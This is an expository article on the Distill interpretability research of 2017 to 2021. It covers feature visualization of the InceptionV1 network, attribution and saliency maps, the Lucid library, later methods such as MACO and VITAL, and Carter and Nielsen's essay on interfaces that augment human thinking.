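# Interpretability as interface design: the Distill research program of 2017 to 2021 and what followed

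## Image classifiers and how researchers looked inside them before 2017

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A neural network is a program built from many simple numerical units. Its behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure sets the weights from examples, so nobody knows in advance what any of them is for. Between 2017 and 2021, a group of researchers including Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Shan Carter published work in the web journal Distill that treated interpretability partly as a problem of interface design. An interface here means the display a person uses to inspect a model, including the objects it shows and the operations it allows.

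### InceptionV1

Nearly all of the group's work concerns one image classifier. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* and called it GoogLeNet, though later writers mostly call it InceptionV1. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and sorts it into one of 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some categories are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The training set had about 1.2 million images. The combined predictions of seven copies of the network won the 2014 ImageNet contest, with the right category missing from the top five on 6.67% of images. The same error rate was 10.07% for a single copy given a single view of each image.

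Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that they used this network because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful to a human observer, and that they were still investigating why. The choice matters for everything that follows, because neurons in other networks may well be harder to interpret.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means it applies the same detectors at every position in the image. Researchers call each detector a channel. In the first layer, a channel is a grid of weights, 7 by 7 for each of the three colours. The network lays the grid over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result, called an activation, measures how strongly the detector responds at that spot. The network then moves the grid two pixels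 along and repeats the calculation. Higher layers do the same to the activations of the layer below, so their detectors can respond to combinations of simpler features over a wider area.

The main part of the network is a stack of nine modules, which the Distill articles label mixed3a to mixed5b. Each module runs detectors of several sizes side by side (1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5, plus a path that pools neighbouring activations) and stacks up the results. In mixed3a these paths contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, which makes 256. Szegedy and colleagues give the following sizes:

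| Layers | Grid of positions | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a, mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 256, 480 |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 512, 512, 512, 528, 832 |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 832, 1,024 |

Later layers of the network keep less detail about where things are and have more detectors for what they are. The appendix to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows the channels layer by layer. Channels in mixed3a respond to small textures, and those in mixed3b respond to more complex but still very local textures. One channel in the later layer mixed5a responds to several kinds of ball.

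For each image, a layer produces a three-dimensional block of activations. Two axes give the position in the image and the third gives the channel. In mixed4a the block holds 14 × 14 × 512 numbers, or 100,352. A single entry, layer[x, y, z], is the activation of one neuron, which is one detector at one place. The entries for one channel across all positions form a small map of where in the image that detector fired. The 512 entries at one position record everything the layer detected there. Much of the later interface work consists of deciding which of these slices to show people.

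### Logits and gradients

After mixed5b the network averages each of the 1,024 channels over its 49 positions, and a last layer turns those averages into 1,000 scores, one for each category. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, and one can think of it as the evidence for its category. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(k)),

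where s(c) is the logit of category c and the sum runs over all the categories k. The distinction has practical consequences. Suppose there were only three categories, with logits 4, 2 and 0. The first would get a probability of 0.87. If the second logit drops to 0, the first probability climbs to 0.96, although the evidence for the first category has not changed at all. So anyone who wants to know what counts as evidence for a category does better to ask about the logit.

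The gradient, the rate at which an output changes with an input, connects any of these numbers to the image. If a tiny increase in the red value of one pixel raises the logit for "pomeranian" by twice as much, the gradient for that value is 2. The image contains 150,528 such values, three for each pixel, and a procedure called backpropagation computes the gradient for all of them in a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights. To look inside a finished network, researchers keep the weights fixed and compute gradients for the image instead. These gradients are reliable only for small changes, because a deep network is far from linear.

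*Feature Visualization* divides the field at the time into two threads. One generates images to find out what a neuron, a channel or a whole network responds to. The other, attribution, estimates how much each part of an existing image contributed to the output. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) instead sorts the methods into three classes, partly by the algorithm they use. But the two threads correspond to two uses of a gradient, following it to change the image step by step and displaying it directly.

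### Images that excite a neuron

The first approach goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. For a unit in the first layer it is enough to draw its weights as a picture. Higher up this no longer works, since the weights apply to other units and not to pixels. One could search the data for the inputs that excite the unit most, which are now usually called dataset examples, but Erhan and colleagues saw difficulties with that. How many examples should one keep? What do they have in common, and which part of each one made the unit fire? They proposed to search over all possible images instead:

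x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h(x) is the activation of the chosen unit and ‖x‖ is the overall size of the pixel values. The constraint is there because otherwise the search could raise the activation just by making the pixels more extreme. They called the method activation maximization. It starts from random pixels, computes the gradient of the activation, moves the image a little way along it, rescales the image to the average size of a real one, and repeats until the activation stops rising much.

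The researchers used small, non-convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or on 12 by 12 patches of natural images. To their surprise, nine random starting points mostly led to roughly the same picture, and some units in the third layer produced shapes resembling digits. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the different starting points no longer led to the same picture. The researchers suspected that the method had worked only because the data were simple, but they hoped that convolutional networks might make it work on more complex data.

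Four years later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to a classifier trained on ImageNet. They maximized the logit of a category, minus a penalty on large pixel values, and got pictures with barely recognizable fragments of the category. Maximizing the probability instead gave poor results, which they attributed to the effect described above, where the search can succeed by suppressing the other categories. *Feature Visualization* reports the same experience but leaves open another explanation, that softmax is hard to optimize through. Without stronger constraints, the search tends to fill the image with fine noise that excites the neuron but is meaningless to a person. Preventing this became the main technical problem of the field.

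These methods reached the general public in June 2015 through *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. In it, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) turned random noise into images of bananas by requiring neighbouring pixels to resemble each other, as they do in photographs. They also showed that such images can reveal problems that a network's accuracy figures alone would not. The images for "dumbbell" included muscular arms. The network had apparently learned the arm as part of the object, perhaps because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without one.

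The post is better known for a variation on the method. The user chooses a photograph and a layer, and the procedure strengthens whatever the layer already responds to by changing the photograph to increase the sum of the layer's squared activations. A cloud that slightly excites a bird detector becomes a little more like a bird, which excites the detector more, and after enough rounds there is a detailed bird in the sky. Low layers add strokes and ornament, while high layers add animals and buildings. Two weeks later the same three released the code as *DeepDream* (2015), which let anyone supply an image and set the layer, the number of rounds and the zoom. Google wrote in its 2018 announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that DeepDream "grew into a small art movement". DeepDream gives a rough idea of how abstract a layer is, but it explains very little about any particular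 neuron because all the channels in the layer act on the picture at once.

### Marking the pixels that mattered

The other line of work begins with a given photograph and a given category. Simonyan and colleagues started from a simple case, in which the category's logit is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Close to any particular image, a deep network behaves approximately like such a sum, with the gradient supplying the weights. So they computed the gradient of the logit with respect to the image, took the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colours, and drew the result as a picture in which bright spots mark influential pixels. This picture is called a saliency map, and readers now usually see it as a heatmap laid over the photograph.

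There is some evidence that the maps pick out the right region. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, with an error of 46.4%. The winner's error was 29.9%, but the network Simonyan's group used had been trained without any information about where objects were. However, a map marks the pixels where a small change would move the score most, and those may cover only the most distinctive part of the object. Later attribution methods use other formulas, and their results do not always agree.

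Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at every position. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the classification to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the channel that fired most strongly in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. The car result shows that a network's strongest activations are not necessarily the reasons for its decision. The test requires a separate run of the network for every position of the square.

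Zeiler and Fergus also used what they called a deconvnet to run activations backwards through the network and recover the pixel patterns behind them. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is almost the same calculation as the gradient. The image patches that most excited one channel seemed to have nothing in common until the deconvnet picked out the grass in the background. Similar pictures of an earlier prize-winning network revealed faults in its first two layers. Zeiler and Fergus made the first-layer detectors smaller and moved them in shorter steps, which improved accuracy, and few later visualizations have led to such a concrete benefit.

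### A webcam and a grid of activations

All of these methods produced pictures for papers. *Playing with Convnets*, which Yosinski and Lipson presented at a machine-learning conference in December 2014, was a demonstration that visitors could operate. It connected a video camera to a trained network and displayed the activations as they changed. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) described the finished tool, which was released as open-source software. The tool came with a network very similar to AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, rather than InceptionV1.

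The screen shows the camera image next to all the activations of one layer. For the fifth convolutional layer that means 256 small grey pictures, one per channel, each a map of 13 by 13 positions. The user selects a channel, and the other panels update to show:

- an enlarged view of its activations, with a deconvnet picture of what in the current scene is causing them;
- nine images generated to excite the channel;
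- the nine patches from the training set that excited it most, each with its own deconvnet picture.

This lets the user run small experiments. Channel 151 in that layer fires for a person's face and keeps firing when the person moves back, turns, or changes the lighting. It also fires for the faces of cats and lions. ImageNet has no category for faces, so the network must have developed the detector as an intermediate step towards other categories. Channel 2 shows why the panels belong together. Its top nine training patches are all dogs, and a researcher who saw only those would call it a dog-face detector. But it also responded to flowers on a blanket in the camera feed, and the generated images contain hints of flowers too.

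While using the tool, Yosinski and colleagues also noticed that the network's output was unstable when the camera showed a room with none of the 1,000 categories in it. They had expected steady, low probabilities, but the probabilities jumped about, often in response to camera noise alone. The detectors in lower layers were much more stable. These findings came from the people who built the tool, who did not run a user study to test whether it would help anyone else understand a network better.

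### The complaint of 2018

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* opens by criticizing the work of these years. According to Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, machine-learning researchers had developed powerful methods, including feature visualization and attribution, but had studied each one in isolation and neglected to turn them into something people could use. Researchers in human-computer interaction had begun to build rich displays for neural networks but had not engaged deeply with those methods. This left "impoverished interfaces". Their first example is the saliency map, which shows one category at a time and gives the user no way to find out what the network detected at a bright spot.

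The displays of the time partly support the complaint. *DeepEyes*, by Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, gave people training a network an elaborate system of linked views, but these mainly showed accuracy curves, histograms and a heatmap of activations. The web tool in Worring's *Plug-and-Play Interactive Deep Network Visualization* let users upload their own models and view the maximum activations of chosen units, or saliency maps. The webcam tool looks like one of the few exceptions the complaint allows for, since it put generated images, dataset examples and live activations on the same screen. Even there, a user could find out that a channel responded to faces and which pixels had activated it, but not how much that channel had contributed to the answer "Egyptian cat".

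Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues thought that the neglect of interface design had harmed the methods as well as the displays. Nobody was trying to combine the techniques in one interface, so researchers had little reason to make them general enough to work together.

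## 2017: Generating images that show what a neuron detects

DeepDream pictures show a whole layer at once. *Feature Visualization*, published in Distill in November 2017, four months before *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, included a separate picture for every channel in InceptionV1's nine main modules. Most of its techniques came from earlier work, but the article combined them into a method that worked from the lower modules to the top. It also discussed at some length how the pictures can mislead.

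### The procedure

The user first chooses what to maximize. In the notation used above, with a colon for "all of them", the article lists five options:

| Objective | Quantity to increase |
|---|---|
| Neuron | layer[x, y, z] |
| Channel | layer[:, :, z] |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | layer[:, :, :]² |
| Class logit | the category's score before softmax |
| Class probability | the category's score after softmax |

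Most of the article's images maximize a channel's activation. Each neuron in the lower layers responds to only a small patch of the image, so the images for those layers repeat one motif throughout.

The rest is the loop of activation maximization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly moves the image a little way along the gradient. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of these methods, write one step as

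x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x(t),

where a is the activation and ε is a step size that the user finds by trial.

The survey also suggests why a class probability is harder to maximize than a logit. The gradient of a probability p has p as a factor. With 1,000 categories and a starting image of noise, p may begin near 0.001, so the first steps hardly change the image. Taking the logarithm removes this factor, and Nguyen and colleagues report that this works well. *Feature Visualization* reports that a similar trick worked no better than maximizing the raw probability.

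### Noise

The loop fails when run as described. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimized for "bell pepper" in CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency noise, meaning detail that changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Feature Visualization* reports that running the loop long enough usually reveals some of what the neuron detects, but noise still dominates the image.

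The three researchers did not fully understand what causes the noise, but they thought an important part of it was the way the network skips pixels. InceptionV1's first layer moves its 7-by-7 grid two pixels at a time, so pixels along each axis alternate between falling under three and four placements of the grid, which makes 9, 12 or 16 placements in two dimensions. Neighbouring pixels therefore receive gradients of different sizes, in a checkerboard pattern that an optimizer following the gradient copies into the image. Pooling steps higher in the network add their own patterns.

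### Three ways to suppress it

The usual remedy is regularization, which here means any penalty or constraint that keeps the search among plausible images. The simplest version maximizes a(x) − λR(x), where R measures how implausible the image is and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

One family of methods penalizes high frequencies. R can be the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, or the procedure can blur the image slightly at every step. Both weaken real edges along with the noise, because an edge is also a sharp change between neighbouring pixels. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, helps a little.

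Another family of methods searches for images that still excite the neuron after small random changes. Before each step, the procedure shifts, rotates or rescales the image. A noise pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid stops working once the image moves by a pixel, while a real feature such as an eye remains recognizable. Even small changes were very effective.

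The strongest methods learn from data what images look like. Nguyen and colleagues describe one in which a generator network G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. The search runs over codes instead of pixels, maximizing a(G(h)), so it can only reach pictures that the generator can produce. This method gives the most photorealistic results, but nobody can be sure which parts come from the classifier under study and which from the generator. In one fairly reassuring test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with their colour channels swapped, and the pictures made for it with a generator showed the swapped colours too. However, this test covers only one kind of mismatch, and a large one. In their survey, they also warn that a powerful generator may raise the risk of misleading pictures.

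*Feature Visualization* arranges these approaches on a spectrum from unregularized optimization to real photographs from the dataset. Optimizing without regularization produces an adversarial example, which reveals little about how the network behaves in normal use. Real photographs are realistic, but they contain many things that have nothing to do with the neuron. Stronger regularization makes an image look more like a photograph, but may also introduce more of this irrelevant content.

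### Searching among waves instead of pixels

The article's largest technical contribution concerns the coordinates used to search for an image. Mordvintsev had already found that the pictures improved greatly when he evened out the frequencies in the gradient. Olah reinterpreted this as ordinary gradient ascent with the image described in different coordinates.

In a Fourier description, an image is a sum of waves, with broad waves for gradual changes and fine ones for sharp detail. The optimizer adjusts a set of numbers z, and the image is

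x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where F⁻¹ turns wave strengths into pixels and w multiplies each wave by a fixed factor. The researchers chose the factors so that all frequencies have equal energy, which in practice means large factors for broad waves. Suppose w is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine one, and the gradient with respect to the two waves is the same. A plain gradient step then changes the broad wave 100 times as much, because the factor enters once when the gradient passes back to z and again when z turns into an image. (With Adam, the optimizer they used, which rescales each step, the ratio is nearer to 10.) Fine detail can still appear if the gradient keeps asking for it, but it builds up slowly.

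Colours need similar treatment because a pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. The researchers measured these correlations in the training images and switched to colour axes that vary independently.

This kind of change of coordinates is a standard optimization technique called preconditioning. It does not change which images are optimal, only the path the search takes. *Feature Visualization* left open whether it only speeds up the search or also steers it towards more natural images. The images kept improising as the number of steps grew, which suggests that the search was slow and had not finished. But the change of coordinates also reduced noise when every other regularizer was off.

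The final recipe runs for 2,560 steps with a learning rate of 0.05. At each step it adds a border of 16 pixels, shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the border.

### Lucid

In March 2018 Google released the software as an open-source library called Lucid, with notebooks that ran in a web browser without any setup. The library lets the user change the objective, the description of the image and the random transformations independently of one another. One line of code produces a feature image. The tutorial prints the score that each image has reached after 512 steps, which shows what the ingredients do:

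| Channel of mixed4a | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 476 | no transformations | 2,420 |
| 476 | shifts of up to 2 pixels | 1,853 |
| 476 | full set of transformations | 1,196 |
| 2 | ordinary pixels and colours | 809 |
| 2 | Fourier waves and independent colours | 1,191 |

Each of these figures from Lucid comes from a single run with a random starting point, so only the large differences are meaningful. The transformations reduce the score by about half, presumably because they rule out patterns that depend on exact alignment. The Fourier description gives a higher score in the same number of steps, as expected if ordinary pixels make the search slow.

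Lucid came to include sets of notebooks for three later Distill articles, and from version 0.3 it gave access to 27 vision models. It was always research code maintained by volunteers. It never supported version 2 of TensorFlow, the machine-learning framework it depends on. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists it as archived, with its last change in February 2023. Lucent, an unaffiliated project, adapted the code for PyTorch, a rival framework, and Youngjin Shin has built a web playground that reproduces *Feature Visualization* for more than 1,500 units of InceptionV1.

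### Why not just use photographs?

Dataset examples are much easier to obtain than optimized images, but the article prefers optimization mainly because it separates what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. A photograph of a bird on a branch, an example from the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, may activate a neuron because of the bird or the branch. An optimized image starts from noise and contains only what the search put there. *Feature Visualization* illustrates this with channels of mixed4a, captioned with questions such as whether they detect baseballs or stripes, or animal faces or snouts.

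The best demonstration I know of in this literature is from Nguyen and colleagues, who confirmed the cause with a separate experiment.

They optimized an image until a captioning network described it as a bird sitting on a branch, but the image showed branches and no bird. They then used Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still reported a bird.

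Optimization can also produce an image that activates a neuron more strongly than any image in the dataset. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) compared an optimized image with all 1,431,167 images in ImageNet for one example unit. The best photograph produced an activation of 40.55, and the optimized image produced 72.42. Optimization also works without photographs, which matters when a dataset is not freely available. The Lucid notebook for the article could not reproduce the article's dataset examples because of restrictions on ImageNet.

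However, if an image excites a unit almost twice as much as any image in a collection of 1.4 million, the network will probably never receive anything like it in use. An optimized image shows a pattern that is enough to make the neuron fire, but dataset examples are needed to determine whether this pattern is also what makes it fire on ordinary photographs. Dataset examples also show weak and moderate activations, while optimization normally shows only one extreme. Experiments from 2020 onwards tested whether people learn more from optimized images or dataset examples.

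Researchers can also look for causes without optimization. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied vision transformers, a newer type of network that mixes information across the whole image. In these networks, the patch where a feature fires most strongly often appears alongside the cause of the activation but isn't the cause itself. They used attribution to trace each activation in real photographs back to the patches that drove it. One feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth turned out to need eyes and a nose as well.

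### Several images for one neuron

An optimized image can be perfectly genuine and still show only one of the things a neuron responds to. The article's remedy is to optimize several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image it computes a Gram matrix, an idea from artistic style transfer:

G(i, j) = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j], summed over all positions x, y.

An entry is large when channels i and j fire strongly at the same places. The matrix thus records which features occur together but not where in the image they occur. The procedure then writes each matrix as one long vector and adds to the objective the term

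C = − Σ vec(G_a) · vec(G_b) / (‖vec(G_a)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖), summed over all pairs of different images a and b.

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It is 1 when the images have the same mixture of features and 0 when they share none. Four images make 12 ordered pairs, so C ranges from −12, when all four have the same mixture, to 0.

Channel 143 of mixed4a seems to detect the texture of fur, which is clearer from a set of diverse optimized images than from a single one. The single image has two eyes and only downward-curving edges, which misleadingly suggests that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse images all have the texture of fur, but some have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards. Dataset examples broadly confirm the fur hypothesis, and they include a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

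The diversity term can introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes. It can also make the images differ in unnatural ways. For the channel in mixed5a that responds to balls, the method does not neatly put soccer balls in one image and tennis balls in another.

### Cats, foxes and cars

The images for unit 55 of mixed4e show cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Unlike the diverse images of fur or balls, they have no common theme. Researchers now call such a unit a polysemantic neuron. No label like "this neuron detects X" will describe it well, and better images only make that clearer. *Feature Visualization* concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network, which casts serious doubt on its own practice of showing one picture per channel. The later Circuits articles considered a possible explanation, superposition, in which a layer stores more features than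 it has neurons.

The meaningful unit may be a combination of neurons rather than a single neuron. A layer's activations can be treated as coordinates in a space where each neuron is an axis and any weighted combination of neurons is a direction. The same procedure can optimize an image for a direction. For example, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gives a black-and-white mosaic. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had found in 2013 that random directions seemed as meaningful as single neurons, but Bau, Zhou and colleagues found in 2017 that single neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than neurons, and their published examples were hand-picked. They wrote that they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether particularly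 meaningful ones exist.

### Making it work on larger networks

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the recipe failed on modern classifiers such as large ResNets and vision transformers, however many random transformations they applied. They generated ten images for each of a vision transformer's 1,000 categories and averaged the images' frequencies. The images had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do, so boosting the broad waves was apparently no longer enough. Older networks such as VGG did not produce this excess.

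Their method, MACO, removes the choice. Each wave in a Fourier description has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. People recognize objects mainly from the phase. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of natural images and optimizes only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with r fixed and φ free.

MACO keeps the total amount of each frequency in the image fixed, which prevents high-frequency noise from building up and halves the number of values to optimize. It needs only two transformations, random crops and added noise. When Fel and colleagues showed six other classifiers the images made for a ResNet, the classifiers recognized the intended category in 82 to 97% of cases, compared with 20 to 64% for the 2017 method. In a study with 174 participants, MACO's images also helped people predict a network's responses, while the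 2017 images gave no significant advantage over seeing no images.

Removing the crops and the noise more than doubled the logit that the images reached, from about 5 to 12, but made the images less natural, so there is a trade-off between realism and activation here too. Fel and colleagues point out that if a network relies on something unnatural, an accurate picture of it may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images, and MACO does not allow this.

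Instead of maximizing the neuron's activation, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects real images that excite the neuron, records how the activations in earlier layers are distributed, and optimizes an image until its activations have a similar distribution. A picture tiled with dozens of eyes would not match, because it has far more strong eye activations than any photograph. For neurons inside the network, the method also weights each activation by its relevance to the neuron, so grass behind an animal should not appear in the picture of an ear. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the category of 67% of VITAL's images for a ResNet50, compared with 13% for MACO, 7% for the 2017 recipe and 69% for real photographs.

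MACO does much worse in this comparison than in its own evaluation, although the judge, the network and the image size all differ. More importantly, CLIP measures whether an image is recognizable, and a recognizable image may still not show what the neuron detects. VITAL moves far towards the dataset end of the 2017 spectrum. If every reference photograph contains the same irrelevant object, only the relevance weights can keep that object out of the generated image.

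Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn that spectrum into a formula. Instead of one best image, they sample images with probability

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image and s(x) is the activation of the feature. With β at 0 this gives ordinary images, and a larger β favours stronger activations. They also identify a weakness in dataset search: with a fixed threshold, many of the chosen photographs only just exceed it, and a small change in the threshold can replace them and seem to change the feature's meaning. Nobody can write down p(x), so a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, takes its place. That brings back the old question of what comes from the generator.

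### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied the same procedure to new targets. *SALVE* (2025) optimizes images for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent activations using a few features from a large learned set. This is one answer to the problem of unit 55, since the autoencoder supplies the directions. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the 2017 method to picture directions that stand for human concepts such as "boat" or "cat", and reports that without random transformations the result is still often high-frequency noise. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to picture the neurons behind a prediction. Visitors to the public website of Serre Lab's *LENS Project* can look up an ImageNet category and see feature images of its ten most important concepts. For "espresso" these include black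 coffee, foam and the handle of the cup, which the site marks as a bias.

Neuroscientists also use the method. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied it to a model that predicts brain scans from video. They optimized still images for seven regions of the visual cortex, using Fourier waves and 3,000 steps. The patterns grew larger and more organized from the first visual area to the fourth, which matches what neuroscientists know about these areas. Images for a region that responds to faces contained eyes, noses and mouths, but images for a region that responds to places showed only straight lines, which the researchers declined to interpret.

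The highest predicted response to a face image Bladon and Bent generated was 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for the one photograph of a face they tried. But the image with the highest response was not clearly the most face-like from the five runs, so they recommend that a person look through several runs and choose a representative image instead of taking the one with the highest activation.

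## 2017: The argument that interface design is a research problem

*Feature Visualization* gave researchers pictures of what neurons detect. A few weeks later, in December 2017, Distill published *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, in which Carter and Nielsen (2017) proposed that people could learn to think with the representations inside a neural network. They used typefaces and shoes as examples and did not try to explain a classifier, but their essay is probably the group's fullest defence of interface design as research. They thought interface design meant inventing "the fundamental primitives human beings think and create with", as the inventors of the alphabet and musical notation had done. They complained that many people in AI saw it as making things pretty or easy to use, a job to hand to somebody else.

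### Two ideas of what computers are for

The essay contrasts two uses of a computer. In cognitive outsourcing, a person gives the machine a problem and gets back an answer, such as the path of an artillery shell, the best move in Go or the category of an image. The person's way of thinking does not change. In cognitive transformation, people absorb new objects and operations from the machine into their own thinking. A practised Photoshop user may think of applying the clone stamp to a particular layer, a thought nobody could have had before the program existed. Older examples include words, maps and the method Descartes published in 1637 for turning geometry into algebra. Carter and Nielsen call all of these cognitive technologies, and they wanted AI to help invent more of them.

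They trace the second view to Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at Stanford Research Institute. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) suggested that the tools people use to write down and rearrange symbols affect both their language and their capacity for thought. He explored this idea by tying a pencil to a brick to make it a worse tool. A sentence that took 7 seconds to type and 20 seconds to write by hand took longer with the brick, and the writing was less precise. He reasoned that if people had only ever had such pencils, they would keep records differently, calculate less and arrive at different concepts. The brick demonstrates only that a clumsy tool slows writing, and Engelbart himself thought it gave his hypothesis no more than "a little intuitive substantiation".

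The contrast is sharper in the essay than in Engelbart's report. His definition of augmentation includes faster solutions to problems people already have, as well as better comprehension. He imagines an architect designing a building on a screen while a computer "clerk" works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect outsources that calculation but still designs the building. A single tool can therefore both outsource and augment thinking, so it should be judged by which parts of the thinking it leaves to the person.

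Nielsen had developed the idea of cognitive technology in *Thought as a Technology* (2016). He observed that mathematicians and physicists often reason with mental pictures that never appear in their papers, partly because such pictures are hard to print. He built a prototype that uses a surface to show the energy of a particle moving along a line, so anyone who masters the interface has to learn some physics. He contrasts this with Microsoft Word, which people can master without learning to write well.

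### The font tool

Carter and Nielsen's essay includes a working example that uses a generative model, a network that produces new outputs resembling its training data. James Wexler had trained the model on more than 50,000 fonts from the web. Each image of a letter has 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers, and the model generates it from only 40 numbers, called latent variables. To reproduce so many fonts from so few numbers, the model has to find regularities in how fonts vary.

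To make a tool for bolding, the two researchers picked some bold fonts and some non-bold ones, took the latent variables of each, and subtracted one average from the other:

b = mean(z of the bold fonts) − mean(z of the non-bold fonts)

z_new = z + α · b

Here z is the list of 40 latent variables for a font, b is the "bolding vector", and α sets how much bolder the font becomes. A negative α makes it lighter. The bolding vector is an example of an attribute vector, a technique Larsen and colleagues introduced in 2016. Readers of the essay could make their own attribute vector by dragging five to ten sans-serif fonts into one box and five to ten serif fonts into another. *Feature Visualization* had left open how to find meaningful directions among a network's neurons. The font tool, which uses a different kind of network, finds a direction by simple arithmetic on the user's examples of a concept.

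The formula is slightly simplified, because the font model's latent vectors all have the same length and the tool uses a form of addition that preserves it. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, describes a related problem with moving in a straight line between two examples. In a typical space of 100 latent variables, nearly every vector has a length close to 10, but the midpoint between two of them has a length of about 7. Almost no such points occur in training, so the model draws them badly. White avoids this by moving along an arc.

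When the bolding tool emboldens a capital A, it moves the bar down and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, so the small triangle above the bar stays open. A beginner might instead add pixels all round the letter's edges, which would soon fill in the triangle. Many professional designers also preserve this enclosed space, because it keeps the letter legible. The tool roughly preserves the height of letters too, which is another professional norm. The model learned both rules from the fonts, without anyone programming them.

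However, the results are crude. Many of the generated fonts lack the tail on the capital Q, and strong bolding makes the edges rough and the serifs start to disappear. Carter and Nielsen also saw little reason why one vector should work for every font, since designers embolden serif and sans-serif letters quite differently. They expected better techniques to replace attribute vectors within a few years, but thought interfaces would still let users define a concept and then adjust how much of it they want. Today's tools for steering language models work in much the same way.

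A second example comes from Zhu and colleagues, who in 2016 trained a generative model on 50,000 pictures of shoes. The user roughly sketches a sole or a heel, and the program searches for latent variables that produce an image fitting the sketch while staying close to the current shoe. When the user fills in the sole, the whole shoe becomes narrower and sleeker. Carter and Nielsen hoped that using the program would teach people to think about shoes in terms of such changes, instead of "size 11, black", but they did not test whether it did.

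### Why a good interface may look strange

In the font tool, the principle about enclosed space stays hidden inside the model. Carter and Nielsen wanted future interfaces to show such principles and let people work with them directly. They argued that such representations will often look strange at first because they show relationships people have not seen before. They therefore distrusted the common demand for "user-friendly" software that a novice can use at once, which designers usually meet by recombining standard parts. Engelbart had set a precedent for this argument by counting training as one of four means of augmentation, along with physical tools, language and methods.

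Their main example is from physics. In the 1940s, Julian Schwinger and Shin'ichirō Tomonaga described the interaction of light and matter with conventional algebra, while Richard Feynman used diagrams. At a 1948 workshop, the audience acclaimed Schwinger but could make little sense of Feynman. Physicists later realized that the two approaches were mathematically equivalent but that the diagrams were more powerful. Schwinger's students at Harvard seemed to be at a disadvantage without the diagrams, and colleagues elsewhere suspected the students of using them in secret.

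The story shows that first reactions to a notation can be badly wrong, but it gives designers little guidance, because people remember the strange notations that succeeded and forget the ones that failed. Carter and Nielsen accept that strangeness is not useful in itself. Physicists could check Feynman's diagrams against the algebra, but someone who builds an interface from what a network has learned has no comparable check and may present an accident of the training data as a principle.

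### Smiles, clichés and standards

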